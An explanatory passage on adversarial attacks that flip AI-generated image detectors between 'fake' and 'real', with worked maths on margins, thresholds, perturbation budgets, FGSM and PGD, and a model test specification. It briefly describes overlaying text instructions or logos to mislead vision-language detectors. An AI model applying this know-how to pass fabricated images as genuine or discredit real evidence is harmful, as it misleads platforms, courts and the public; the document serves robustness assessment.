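# Adversarial attacks that flip an image detector's label, and how to assess a detector's vulnerability to them

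## What a detector is and what it means to flip its label

A detector is an image classifier with only two answers. Detectors of AI-generated and manipulated images answer "fake" or "real", and people who judge whether a picture is authentic, for a platform or in a legal case, can use that answer to support their decision. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to a picture, usually too small to notice, that makes the detector give the wrong answer.

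A detector that is highly accurate on ordinary pictures may still be vulnerable to attack. In *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that labelled 99.6% of the images in their own benchmark correctly. Its detection rate was 81.6% when they attacked it with the largest perturbations they tried, which they built without any access to the detector. They did not test an attacker who can see inside the detector, who would usually do better.

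### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Detectors often rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 in the file becomes a change of 1/255, or about 0.004.

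The detector turns this list into a single number, the score, and compares it with a fixed cut-off, the threshold. In Wang and colleagues' notation, the detector labels an image x "AI-generated" if f(x) ≥ τ and "real" otherwise, where f(x) is the detector's probability that the image is AI-generated and τ is the threshold.

Most neural detectors first compute a raw score z, called the logit, which can be any real number. The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^−z) then converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 1.2 gives 0.77, and a logit of −1.2 gives 0.23. Unless someone has checked that the detector is calibrated, a probability of 0.77 does not mean that 77 in 100 images with that score are fake.

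The margin is the raw score minus the threshold, both measured on the same scale. With the threshold at a probability of 0.5, which is a logit of 0, an image with a logit of 1.2 has a margin of 1.2 and the label "fake". If the threshold is raised to a logit of 1.0 (a probability of 0.73), the image keeps its label but its margin falls to 0.2. An attack flips the label by pushing the margin across zero. The margin is easier to follow during an attack than the probability, because logits of 8 and 12 both give probabilities above 0.999, although the second is 1.5 times as far from a threshold of 0.

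Some detectors have no trained classifier. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) studies detectors that pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and then measure how much the copy differs from the original. A small difference suggests that the image is fake, so the score is the difference with its sign reversed. The threshold and the margin work as before.

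To illustrate the usual measures of accuracy, suppose a detector gives four fakes logits of 2.5, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, and four real photographs logits of 0.8, −0.5, −1.1 and −2.0. At a threshold of 0, it labels three of the four fakes "fake", a true positive rate of 0.75, and one of the four photographs "fake", a false positive rate of 0.25. At a threshold of 1.0, the true positive rate falls to 0.5 and the false positive rate to 0.

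AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image. The eight images form 16 pairs of one fake and one photograph. The fake has the higher logit in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value of 0 means every photograph scores higher than every fake. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it can stay the same while labels change. For example, subtracting 3 from all eight logits leaves the AUROC at 0.81, but at a threshold of 0 the detector now labels every image "real".

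### Adversarial examples and their size

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) gives the ordinary definition of an adversarial attack. The attack changes the class a model predicts by perturbing the input in a way people do not notice, so the input's true class stays the same. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

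The first part needs care with detectors of fakes, because the true class depends on where an image came from, not on what it shows. A generated portrait is still generated after its pixels shift by a few steps, but a photograph changed in the same way is, strictly speaking, manipulated. Testers who count the photograph as real do so because the scene in it has not changed.

"Small" also needs a definition. Three measures are in common use, and each gives the size of the perturbation, the list of differences between the altered image and the original. The l0 size is the number of values that changed. The l2 size is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker changes one value by 3/255 and another by 4/255, the l0 size is 2, the l2 size is 5/255 and the l-infinity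 size is 4/255. A perturbation budget, written ε, is a cap on one of these sizes, most often the l-infinity size. With an l-infinity budget of ε = 4/255, an attacker can change every value in the image by up to four steps of 1/255.

These measures calculate the numerical size of a change, which only roughly indicates how visible it is. Noppel (2026) notes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* that there are more specialised measures of what a person perceives, such as the structural similarity index for images.

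The study of such attacks began in computer security, with spam filters and malware detectors. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, cites a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments as one sign that the subject was well established before 2014. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues set out a general method for attacking any classifier whose score has a computable slope. They used it to disguise malicious PDF files and to alter an image of a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier labelled it a 7.

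Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep image networks at about the same time. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recount in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the altered photographs could be indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye, and that a variety of networks often misclassified the same altered photograph.

### How 150,528 tiny changes add up

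A linear detector, the simplest kind, shows where the weakness comes from. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds the results, plus a constant, to get the logit. Suppose it takes the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and one fake has a margin of 1.2 at a threshold of 0.

The gradient lists how fast the logit rises as each input value rises. For a linear detector, the gradient is the list of weights. Raising a value with weight +0.001 from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the logit by 0.0001. Even a change from 0 to 1 raises it by only 0.001, so changing any single value barely reduces a margin of 1.2.

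An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can change all the values at once, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights, so that every change reduces the logit. If each value moves by ε, the logit drops by 0.001 × 150,528 × ε, or 150.528 × ε. The drop equals the margin when ε = 1.2/150.528 ≈ 0.00797, or about 2.03/255.

| Change to every value | Margin | Probability of "fake" | Label |
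|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.20 | 0.77 | fake |
| 1/255 | 0.61 | 0.65 | fake |
| 2/255 | 0.02 | 0.50 | fake |
| 3/255 | −0.57 | 0.36 | real |

Files store whole steps, so nobody can save a change of 2.03 steps. Moving every value by two steps and 4,945 of them, about 3%, by a third step is enough. (The sum assumes that no value already sits at the end of its range with nowhere to go.)

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with n inputs and an average weight of size m, a perturbation can move the score by ε × m × n. Adding inputs therefore increases the effect without increasing the perturbation's l-infinity size, provided the weights do not shrink in proportion. Their own test used much smaller pictures, handwritten 3s and 7s with 784 values each. The attack raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but at ε = 0.25, which is about 64 steps out of 255. The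 digits remained legible despite such large changes because they are almost pure black and white.

The effect of such a small change depends almost entirely on its direction. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 2/255 typically shifts the logit of the 150,528-input detector by about 0.003, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. The aimed change of the same size shifts it by 1.18, nearly 400 times as much. A detector that withstands ordinary noise may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack that no viewer could tell from noise.

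Changing 1,201 well-chosen values by their full range would also flip the same label. This changes under 1% of the image but has an l-infinity size of 1. Whether it is smaller than a change of two or three steps everywhere depends on the norm.

Real detectors are not linear, and their gradients differ from image to image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks nonetheless behave linearly enough for the same sum to apply, and they based their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, on that idea. The weakness also appears in networks newer than those of 2014 and in detectors that are not trained classifiers. Demchenko and colleagues found that imperceptible changes could raise the reconstruction error of fakes until the detectors they studied labelled them "real", and that images altered to fool one such detector could also fool another.

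The attacker also has to decide how far past zero to push the score. Biggio and colleagues observed that an attack sample that barely crosses the boundary succeeds under the strict definition, but that adjusting the threshold slightly would make it fail. They therefore had the attacker push the score as low as the budget allows.

### Attacks on the label, the heatmap or both

Many classifiers come with an explanation of each prediction, often a heatmap that highlights the parts of the input that most influenced it. An attacker can therefore target the explanation as well as the label. A prediction-targeted attack, such as the one on the linear detector above, changes the image to try to alter the predicted label, regardless of the effect on the heatmap.

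An explanation-targeted attack changes the heatmap and keeps the label. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, ran such attacks on three detectors of synthetic music, using 100 recordings. They searched for changes to the sound that made the new heatmap as different as possible from the old one, while penalizing audible noise and any change in the prediction. The heatmaps shifted substantially while the recordings kept high scores on measures of audio quality. They scored an attempt as zero if the label changed, which is the outcome a prediction-targeted attack aims for. Such results are evidence about the explanation, but they don't show how hard the label is to flip.

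A dual attack controls both the label and the heatmap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built one for image classifiers. It searches within the budget for the image that minimizes a weighted sum of two losses, one for the distance from the desired label and one for the distance from the desired heatmap. Controlling the heatmap can help the attacker because an ordinary adversarial image may produce one that looks plainly wrong to an analyst. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, report the same contrast for signals such as heart recordings. Attacks on the label alone scattered the explanation widely, whereas their dual attack kept it on a region chosen in advance. Zhang and colleagues also found that an image built to fool one type of explanation method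 often failed against another, so they suggested using several methods together.

The vocabulary is not settled. Noppel uses "prediction-only" for attacks that ignore the explanation and "dual" for attacks that alter both the prediction and the explanation. He has a separate name for attacks that flip the label but preserve the original heatmap. He uses "prediction-targeted" more narrowly, for attacks that force one particular class.

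That narrower sense comes from the older term "targeted attack". In *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on deep networks, a targeted attack steers the model to one specific class, and a non-targeted attack accepts any class except the original. With a thousand classes the difference is large. An attacker who wants a dog labelled as anything else has 999 ways to succeed, and one who wants it labelled "toaster" has one. (An earlier usage, which *Security Matters* (2018) traces to a taxonomy by Marco Barreno, was different again and concerned attacks on a particular input.)

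With two classes, untargeted and targeted attacks have the same goal. The probabilities of "fake" and "real" always add up to 1, so an untargeted attacker who lowers the probability of "fake" from 0.77 also raises the probability of "real" from 0.23, as a targeted attacker would. If p is the probability of "fake", the untargeted attacker usually maximises −log p, while the targeted attacker minimises −log(1 − p). At a logit of 1.2, where p is 0.77, the slopes of these two functions differ in size (0.23 and 0.77), but both attacks push the logit down. The two kinds of attack would differ again if the detector had a third answer, such as "uncertain" or the name of a suspected generator.

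### The two directions of a flip

When an attack flips a label from fake to real, the detector misses a fake. This helps anyone who wants to pass off a fabricated picture as genuine, whether for fraud, propaganda or false evidence. Most of the research assumes an attacker with this goal. Wang and colleagues, for example, define the adversary's goal as getting an AI-generated image classified as real without spoiling its quality or content.

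Flipping a detector's label from real to fake can discredit an authentic image, which helps people whom the image embarrasses or incriminates. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the underlying problem the "liar's dividend". Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a person can dismiss true evidence as fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, describes a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that the audio was cloned. The claim can have some procedural value even if it doesn't convince the judges. A detector that wrongly labeled the video "fake" would give the commander evidence to support it.

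An attacker who wants to discredit a genuine photograph has a harder practical problem than one who makes a fake, because the maker of a fake controls the file before anyone examines it. The original of a genuine photograph may be on a witness's phone, so the attacker must get an altered copy in front of the detector, perhaps by reposting it.

*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tests attacks in both directions on detectors built on vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. It tries to induce "real" by overlaying the word "REAL", an instruction to give that answer, or a Getty Images logo, and "fake" by overlaying a Gemini logo. A test that lets each pixel value change by only a few steps would exclude all of these visible overlays, so a detector could pass it and still fail against a logo.

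Accuracy figures commonly give the two kinds of error equal weight. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) objects that the real-world risks of a mistaken decision can vary. An operator who fears false accusations most will tend to raise the threshold, which makes it harder to flip a real photograph's label to fake and easier to flip a fake's label to real. In the linear example, raising the threshold from a logit of 0 to 1.0 increases the change needed to flip a photograph with a logit of −0.5 from 0.85 steps per value to 2.54. The change needed to flip the fake with a logit of 1.2 falls from 2.03 steps per value to 0.34, so an attacker need only move about a third of its values by one step each.

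## Fixing the terms of the test before any attack is run

Before attacking a detector, an assessor has to decide which way to flip the label, what the attacker can see, which threshold to use, how large a change to allow and which images to use. Each choice affects the results. An assessor who chooses after seeing the results can unintentionally pick terms that make the detector look strong or weak, so it is safer to write the terms down first.

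### The direction of the flip

A platform that screens uploads mainly needs to know how easily a fake can pass as real. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira test only flips from fake to real in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026). A newsroom or court that uses a detector to check genuine pictures also needs to know about flips from real to fake. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues attack both real and fake images in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024).

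Testing both directions is more informative if the results are reported separately. Mavali and colleagues ran a small test of a commercial detector on about 100 images from one dataset. When they raised the attack budget from 4/255 to 8/255, the share of attacked fakes it caught rose from 72% to 82%, but its accuracy on attacked photographs fell from 82% to 69%. They suggest that the heavier noise itself resembled a trace of image generation. Overall accuracy hid both changes because it fell only from 77% to 76%.

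### What the attacker can see

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning as its report AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, defines "evasion" as an attack that alters the input to a finished model but not the model's training data or parameters. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker is in between. The report further divides black-box attacks by what the model returns to the attacker.

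| What the attacker has | NIST's term | Who this could be |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | White-box | Anyone, if the developer has published the model; otherwise an insider or a thief |
| A score for each image submitted | Black-box, score-based | A customer of a service that displays a confidence |
| Only a label for each image submitted | Black-box, decision-based | A user who sees whether a platform flags an upload |
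| Only a surrogate | Black-box, transfer | Someone facing a private system, or one that would notice repeated attempts |

Testing with full access approximates the worst attacker. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, even though these attacks rest on very strong assumptions. If a detector withstands a competent white-box attack, weaker attackers are unlikely to do better. If it fails, the assessor still has to find out whether someone without the parameters could also fool it.

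Keeping a detector's parameters secret may protect it less than it seems to. UnivFD, one of the detectors that Mavali and colleagues attack, passes the image through CLIP, a publicly available image model, and then through a single trained layer. An attacker who knows this design already has nearly the whole network, so the case is gray-box.

The terms also need a query limit for attackers who can query the detector. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per image, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and Mavali and colleagues allowed 500. An operator who blocks accounts after 50 suspicious uploads could justify a much lower limit. Mavali and colleagues regard the surrogate as the realistic starting point for attacks on social media platforms and commercial services, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

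Some real attackers do no optimization. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Among them, researchers found 100 adversarial examples made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. An assessor who tests only small computed perturbations should therefore list such edits as untested, or test them separately.

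### The threshold the detector will run with

Many tests use a threshold of 0.5, which can produce very different error rates in different detectors. In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying AI-image detection, three detectors labelled fewer than 1% of real images "fake" at this threshold, and another labelled 52–59% "fake". Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, report that detectors trained on balanced data often call fakes real. They suspect that the threshold is misplaced for new kinds of fakes.

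The right threshold also depends on the use. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) contrasts news verification, where staff may accept more false alarms so that fewer fakes go unreviewed, with art attribution, where a false alarm labels an artist's own work as synthetic.

An attack that aims for a probability of 0.5 gives wrong results if the detector uses a different threshold. Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.31, which is a logit of −0.80, and gives a fake image a probability of 0.77, a logit of 1.20. An attack that stops just below 0.5 lowers the logit by about 1.20 and is recorded as a success, but the deployed detector still labels the image fake, because the logit has to fall by more than 2.00 to change the label. A high threshold reverses the error. At a threshold of 0.9, a logit of 2.20, a fake with a probability of 0.97 needs a drop of only 1.28, but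 an attack aimed at 0.5 would continue until the logit had dropped by 3.48, which would make the detector look harder to fool than it is.

**Setting the threshold.** An operator can choose the threshold by deciding what share of real photographs the detector may wrongly call fake. The assessor then scores a set of held-out photographs, which appear in neither the training data nor the test. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) gives an exact rule. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

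j = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ρ)⌉,

where ρ is the permitted false positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 2,000 photographs and a rate of 5%, j is 2,001 × 0.95 = 1,900.95, rounded up to 1,901. One photograph sits exactly on the threshold and 99 score above it, so the detector calls 100 of the 2,000 "fake".

The formula uses n + 1 because a new photograph's score can fall into any of 2,001 gaps: below the lowest score, between two neighbouring scores or above the highest. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, each gap is equally likely. Of these gaps, 100 lie above the threshold, so the false positive rate is just under 5%. With only 18 photographs, the formula selects the 19th score, which does not exist, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity.

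A usable threshold needs many calibration photographs. *IdeaLens* (2026), which concerns a detector of AI-generated ideas in text, sets a threshold only where at least 25 false positives are expected among the calibration documents. The same standard would require 500 photographs for a 5% false positive rate, 2,500 for 1% and 25,000 for 0.1%.

A detector's false positive rate can differ from the intended rate when the photographs come from a different source. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) sets thresholds at the 95th percentile of real-image scores, which should give a false positive rate of 5%. The measured rates were 0.8–1.9% on one collection and 4.1–7.6% in another comparison. An assessor should therefore measure the rate again on the test photographs. Some variation is due to chance even when the source is the same. With 2,000 calibration photographs and 1,000 test photographs,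 a nominal 5% rate should come out between about 3.3% and 6.7% in 19 tests out of 20.

After this check the threshold stays fixed. Recalculating it from attacked photographs would give a threshold that the deployed detector never uses.

**Rewriting the objective.** Mamede and colleagues build the threshold into the attack by aiming it at the margin. In terms of the probability p(x) and the operating threshold τ, the margin is

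m(x) = logit(p(x)) − logit(τ), with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

To get a fake labelled "real", the attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that makes m(x + δ) as low as possible while keeping every altered value between 0 and 1. To get a photograph labelled "fake", the attacker makes m(x + δ) as high as possible under the same limits.

Most attack software requires one score for each class and predicts the class with the higher score. Mamede and colleagues therefore give it two scores, 0 for "real" and the margin m(x) for "fake". The predicted class then changes exactly where the margin crosses zero, so software written for a threshold of 0.5 uses the correct threshold instead.

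The correction changes the attacked images when the attack stops at the first success or searches for the smallest change that works. If the attack instead follows only the signs of the logit's gradient and always runs for a fixed number of steps, it produces the same images with or without the correction, because subtracting a constant from the logit doesn't change its gradient. The correction then affects only which images count as successes.

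### The size of the change

A pixel value stored as 128 can range from 124 to 132 under a budget of 4/255, from 120 to 136 under 8/255, and from 112 to 144 under 16/255. These limits are 1.6%, 3.1% and 6.3% of the full range. Many detectors rescale their input again before the first layer, so the assessor has to apply the limit to the pixel values before this rescaling.

The main argument for using 8/255 is comparability with Mamede and colleagues and Mavali and colleagues, who both use it. But a single large budget can hide differences between detectors. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests classifiers of 200 bird species at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.15% at 1/255, so larger budgets could barely reduce it further. A detector that chooses between two labels may not behave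 the same way, but the result is a good reason to include small budgets.

A budget of 8/255 is a convention, and experimental results differ on whether people can see changes of that size. The bird study also asked 330 people whether pictures had been perturbed. They spotted most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that process both images and text, participants identified only 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

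The tasks differed. Participants in the bird study saw examples first and then judged the same picture at several strengths, which probably made the changes easier to spot. Visibility depends on the type of attack too. *Pushing the Frontier* also showed people images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and asked them to pick the half that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others.

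In an older experiment, reported in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered pictures side by side and rated each pair from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8 steps and exceeded 2.5 at 16 and 32. The three studies give no budget that an assessor can call invisible for every attack and picture.

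Researchers often also report measures of image quality, such as PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared change in pixel values (MSE). For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is −10 log₁₀(MSE) decibels, and a higher PSNR means the images are more similar. If every value changes by exactly 8/255, the PSNR is 30.1 decibels. At 4/255 it is 36.1, and at 16/255 it is 24.1. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) points out that PSNR is basically an l2 measure, so it adds little once the assessor has reported the l2 size.

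The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small patches of the two images for brightness, contrast and structure. Its maximum is 1, for identical images. If a perturbation leaves a patch's average brightness unchanged and behaves like noise unrelated to the picture, the formula reduces to

SSIM = (2v + c) / (2v + n + c),

where v is the variance of the original patch, n is the variance of the noise and c is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for values from 0 to 1. Noise of plus or minus 8/255 has a variance of about 0.00098. In a perfectly flat patch of sky, where v is 0, the SSIM is 0.48. In a patch of grass with a variance of 0.01, it is 0.96. The budget is the same, but SSIM penalizes the noise far more where there is no texture to hide it.

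LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between a trained neural network's internal representations of two images. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean the images are less similar.

How well these measures match human judgement depends on the comparison. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how perceptible people found adversarial examples, which is higher than the correlation for l2 distance. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested when people first notice a difference, and found that none of pixel norms, SSIM or distances inside a neural network matched their answers.

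*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 346 people on six attacks that recolour or regenerate parts of an image without a pixel budget. It compared 15 measures with the ratings of individual images, and even the most consistent measure rarely correlated above 0.3. The attack that people found easiest to spot received the best combined score from a set of automatic quality measures. The result may not fully apply to attacks that make small pixel changes, but it is still a strong reason not to use a quality score in place of human viewers.

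An assessor can easily avoid claiming that perturbations are imperceptible. In *RAID*, a benchmark of ready-made attacked images, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255, and chose not to call their perturbations imperceptible. An assessor who wants to make that claim can test it with human participants. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of one study under their protocol at about £215.

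### The images and the route they take

The detector must first work on the unattacked test set. Eddoubi and colleagues found that two published detectors had AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.46 on their images, slightly worse than guessing. An attack on such a detector would prove very little. The researchers retrained several detectors before building their attacks, which raised the AUROC of one of the two to 0.99. Someone assessing a finished product cannot retrain it, because that would create a different detector. If the product fails on clean images, the assessor should report that failure as the result.

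Sample size determines how precise the result can be. If an attack flips half of 900 correctly labelled fakes, the 95% margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points. With 100 fakes, it is nearly 10. Each subgroup also needs enough images. Mamede and colleagues attack 2,000 images balanced across four families of manipulation, or 500 per family, which gives a margin of about 4.4 points. But their images span 36 techniques, an average of 56 per technique, which would give a margin of 13 points.

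The fakes should be balanced across generators. If one generator supplies 80% of them, the overall success rate mostly describes that generator. In *REALIS*, each generator contributes between 1,000 and 12,000 images. Fakes and photographs should also match in file format and compression. Otherwise the detector may be relying on those differences to separate them, and the attack may only be disrupting that shortcut. The dataset that Eddoubi and colleagues start from gives each fake the same format and compression strength as its real counterpart.

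Separate sets of images should be used to train the detector, choose its threshold and test it. Training images tend to get unusually confident scores, and a threshold chosen on the test photographs will fit them better than it fits new ones. Near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph, belong in the same set. The assessor should also record which generators appeared in training, since a detector may have smaller margins on fakes from generators it wasn't trained on.

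Finally, the attack has to account for all processing between the upload and the network. Suppose the system accepts a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and crops it to the central 224 by 224. The network then receives only 4.8% of the pixels, and changes to the rest have no effect. If the system shrinks the whole picture instead, each pixel the network receives blends about 21 original ones. An attack built directly on the small picture assumes that the attacker can feed it straight to the network, which a person uploading a file cannot do.

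The assessor should therefore perturb the full-size upload and include the cropping or shrinking in every step of the attack. Both are simple weighted sums, so gradients pass through them. They also affect the detector differently. Eddoubi and colleagues crop their images because shrinking smooths neighbouring pixels and can distort the faint traces that detectors rely on. An assessor of a deployed system has to crop or shrink images the same way that system does.

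### A completed specification

The detector below is invented, and so are its results on clean images. It runs at the threshold of 0.31 from the earlier example.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 2.3, including all image preparation; the owner has given written permission |
| Question | How often can a small pixel change flip a correct label? |
| Directions | Fake to real (main test) and real to fake; separate results |
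| Access | Full access (main test); labels only, with at most 1,000 queries per image; surrogate only |
| Threshold | 5% false positive rate, set on 2,000 separate photographs; the 1,901st score is 0.31 (logit −0.80) |
| Objective | Push logit + 0.80 below 0 for fakes, and to 0 or above for photographs |
| Budget | l-infinity: 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 (main result), with 16/255 as a stress test |
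| Fake images | 1,000: 250 from each of four generators, two of them absent from training |
| Real images | 1,000 photographs: 500 from each of two sources, in the same proportions as the calibration set; format and compression match the fakes |
| Separation | No image or near-duplicate shared between training, calibration and test |
| Clean check | Proceed if the detector catches at least 800 fakes and wrongly flags 33 to 67 photographs. Result: 920 caught, 47 flagged; proceed |
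| Images to attack | The 920 fakes and 953 photographs with correct labels |
| Route | Perturb the 1,024 by 1,024 upload; shrink to 224 by 224 inside the attack; save as PNG and score the saved file |
| Success | The saved file gets the wrong label at 0.31 and stays within the budget |
| Image quality | Report l2 size, SSIM and LPIPS; do not claim "imperceptible" without a viewer study |
| Not tested | Logos and text overlays, cropping or blurring by the attacker, tampering with training data |

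## Building an attack within a fixed pixel budget

The main test in the specification gives the attacker full access to the detector. The attacker needs an image within the budget whose margin has the opposite sign to the original's, but there are too many candidates to try them all. Even at a budget of 1/255, each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image can stay the same or move one step up or down, so the number of candidates has more than 71,000 digits. With full access, the attacker can calculate the gradient of the margin and use it to search much faster.

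### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Write g₁, g₂, … for the entries of the gradient and δ₁, δ₂, … for the changes to the pixel values. For small changes, the margin behaves almost like a weighted sum:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An l-infinity budget lets each change take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can minimise each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the opposite sign to gᵢ, and its value is then −ε|gᵢ|. Adding up the terms gives the best step and its effect:

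δ = −ε × sign(g), which changes the margin by about −ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

The sum in brackets is the l1 norm of the gradient. To change a photograph's label to "fake", the attacker instead adds ε × sign(g), which raises the margin by the same amount. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The formula is exact for the linear detector described earlier and approximate for deep networks, though the approximation is often good enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a network trained to read handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

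A detector with only two pixels shows how the approximation can fail. Suppose its margin is

m = 10(x₁ − 0.45)² + 2x₂ − 0.81

and a fake has the values (0.5, 0.5). Its margin is 0.025 + 1 − 0.81 = 0.215. The gradient is (20(x₁ − 0.45), 2), which is (1, 2) at this point, so its l1 norm is 3. With ε = 0.1, the formula predicts a margin of 0.215 − 0.3 = −0.085 and therefore a flip. The step leads to (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is actually 0.025 + 0.8 − 0.81 = 0.015, and the label is still "fake".

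The attack failed to flip the label because of the first pixel. Lowering that pixel from 0.5 to 0.45 reduced the margin by 0.025, but the slope changes sign at 0.45, so lowering it further to 0.4 added the 0.025 back. A bigger budget does not reliably help. One step flips this label for budgets between about 0.118 and 0.182, but at 0.2 it overshoots and the margin returns to 0.015.

Some evidence suggests that real networks are especially nonlinear in the direction the attack takes. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they act as a different linear function in each small region of possible inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions along straight lines and found significantly more of them in the FGSM direction than in random directions. This contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version share one linear region. The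 counts don't measure how inaccurate the one-step prediction typically is, because a line can cross many regions whose slopes barely differ.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The attack can avoid this problem by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. In the two-pixel example, a first step of 0.05 leads to (0.45, 0.45), where the margin is 0.09. The gradient there is (0, 2), so the second step leaves the first pixel unchanged and lowers the other to 0.40. The margin is now 0 + 0.8 − 0.81 = −0.01, which flips the label and is the lowest margin possible within the budget.

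Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the usual test of robustness. A careful version for a fake image, with budget ε and step size α, runs as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value of the original, and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.
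2. Calculate the gradient g of the margin at the current image.
3. Subtract α × sign(g).
4. Project onto the budget: move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Calculate the margin, and store the image if its margin is the lowest so far.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the chosen number of iterations.
8. Restart from step 1 with new random amounts, as many times as planned, and return the stored image with the lowest margin of all.

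For a photograph, the attacker adds α × sign(g) and stores the image with the highest margin.

The extra steps find errors that a single step misses. Mądry and colleagues trained two networks on attacked images to make them harder to fool, then measured their robust accuracy, the share of all test images still labelled correctly under attack. One network reads handwritten digits, and the other sorts small colour pictures from the standard CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes.

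| Attack | Digits, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

On the digits, FGSM lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and the strongest attack lowered it by 9.5, so testing with FGSM alone would have missed two-thirds of the drop. This gap matters most for networks with some resistance. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of a digit network with ordinary training from 99.2% to 6.4%.

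### Which quantity to push

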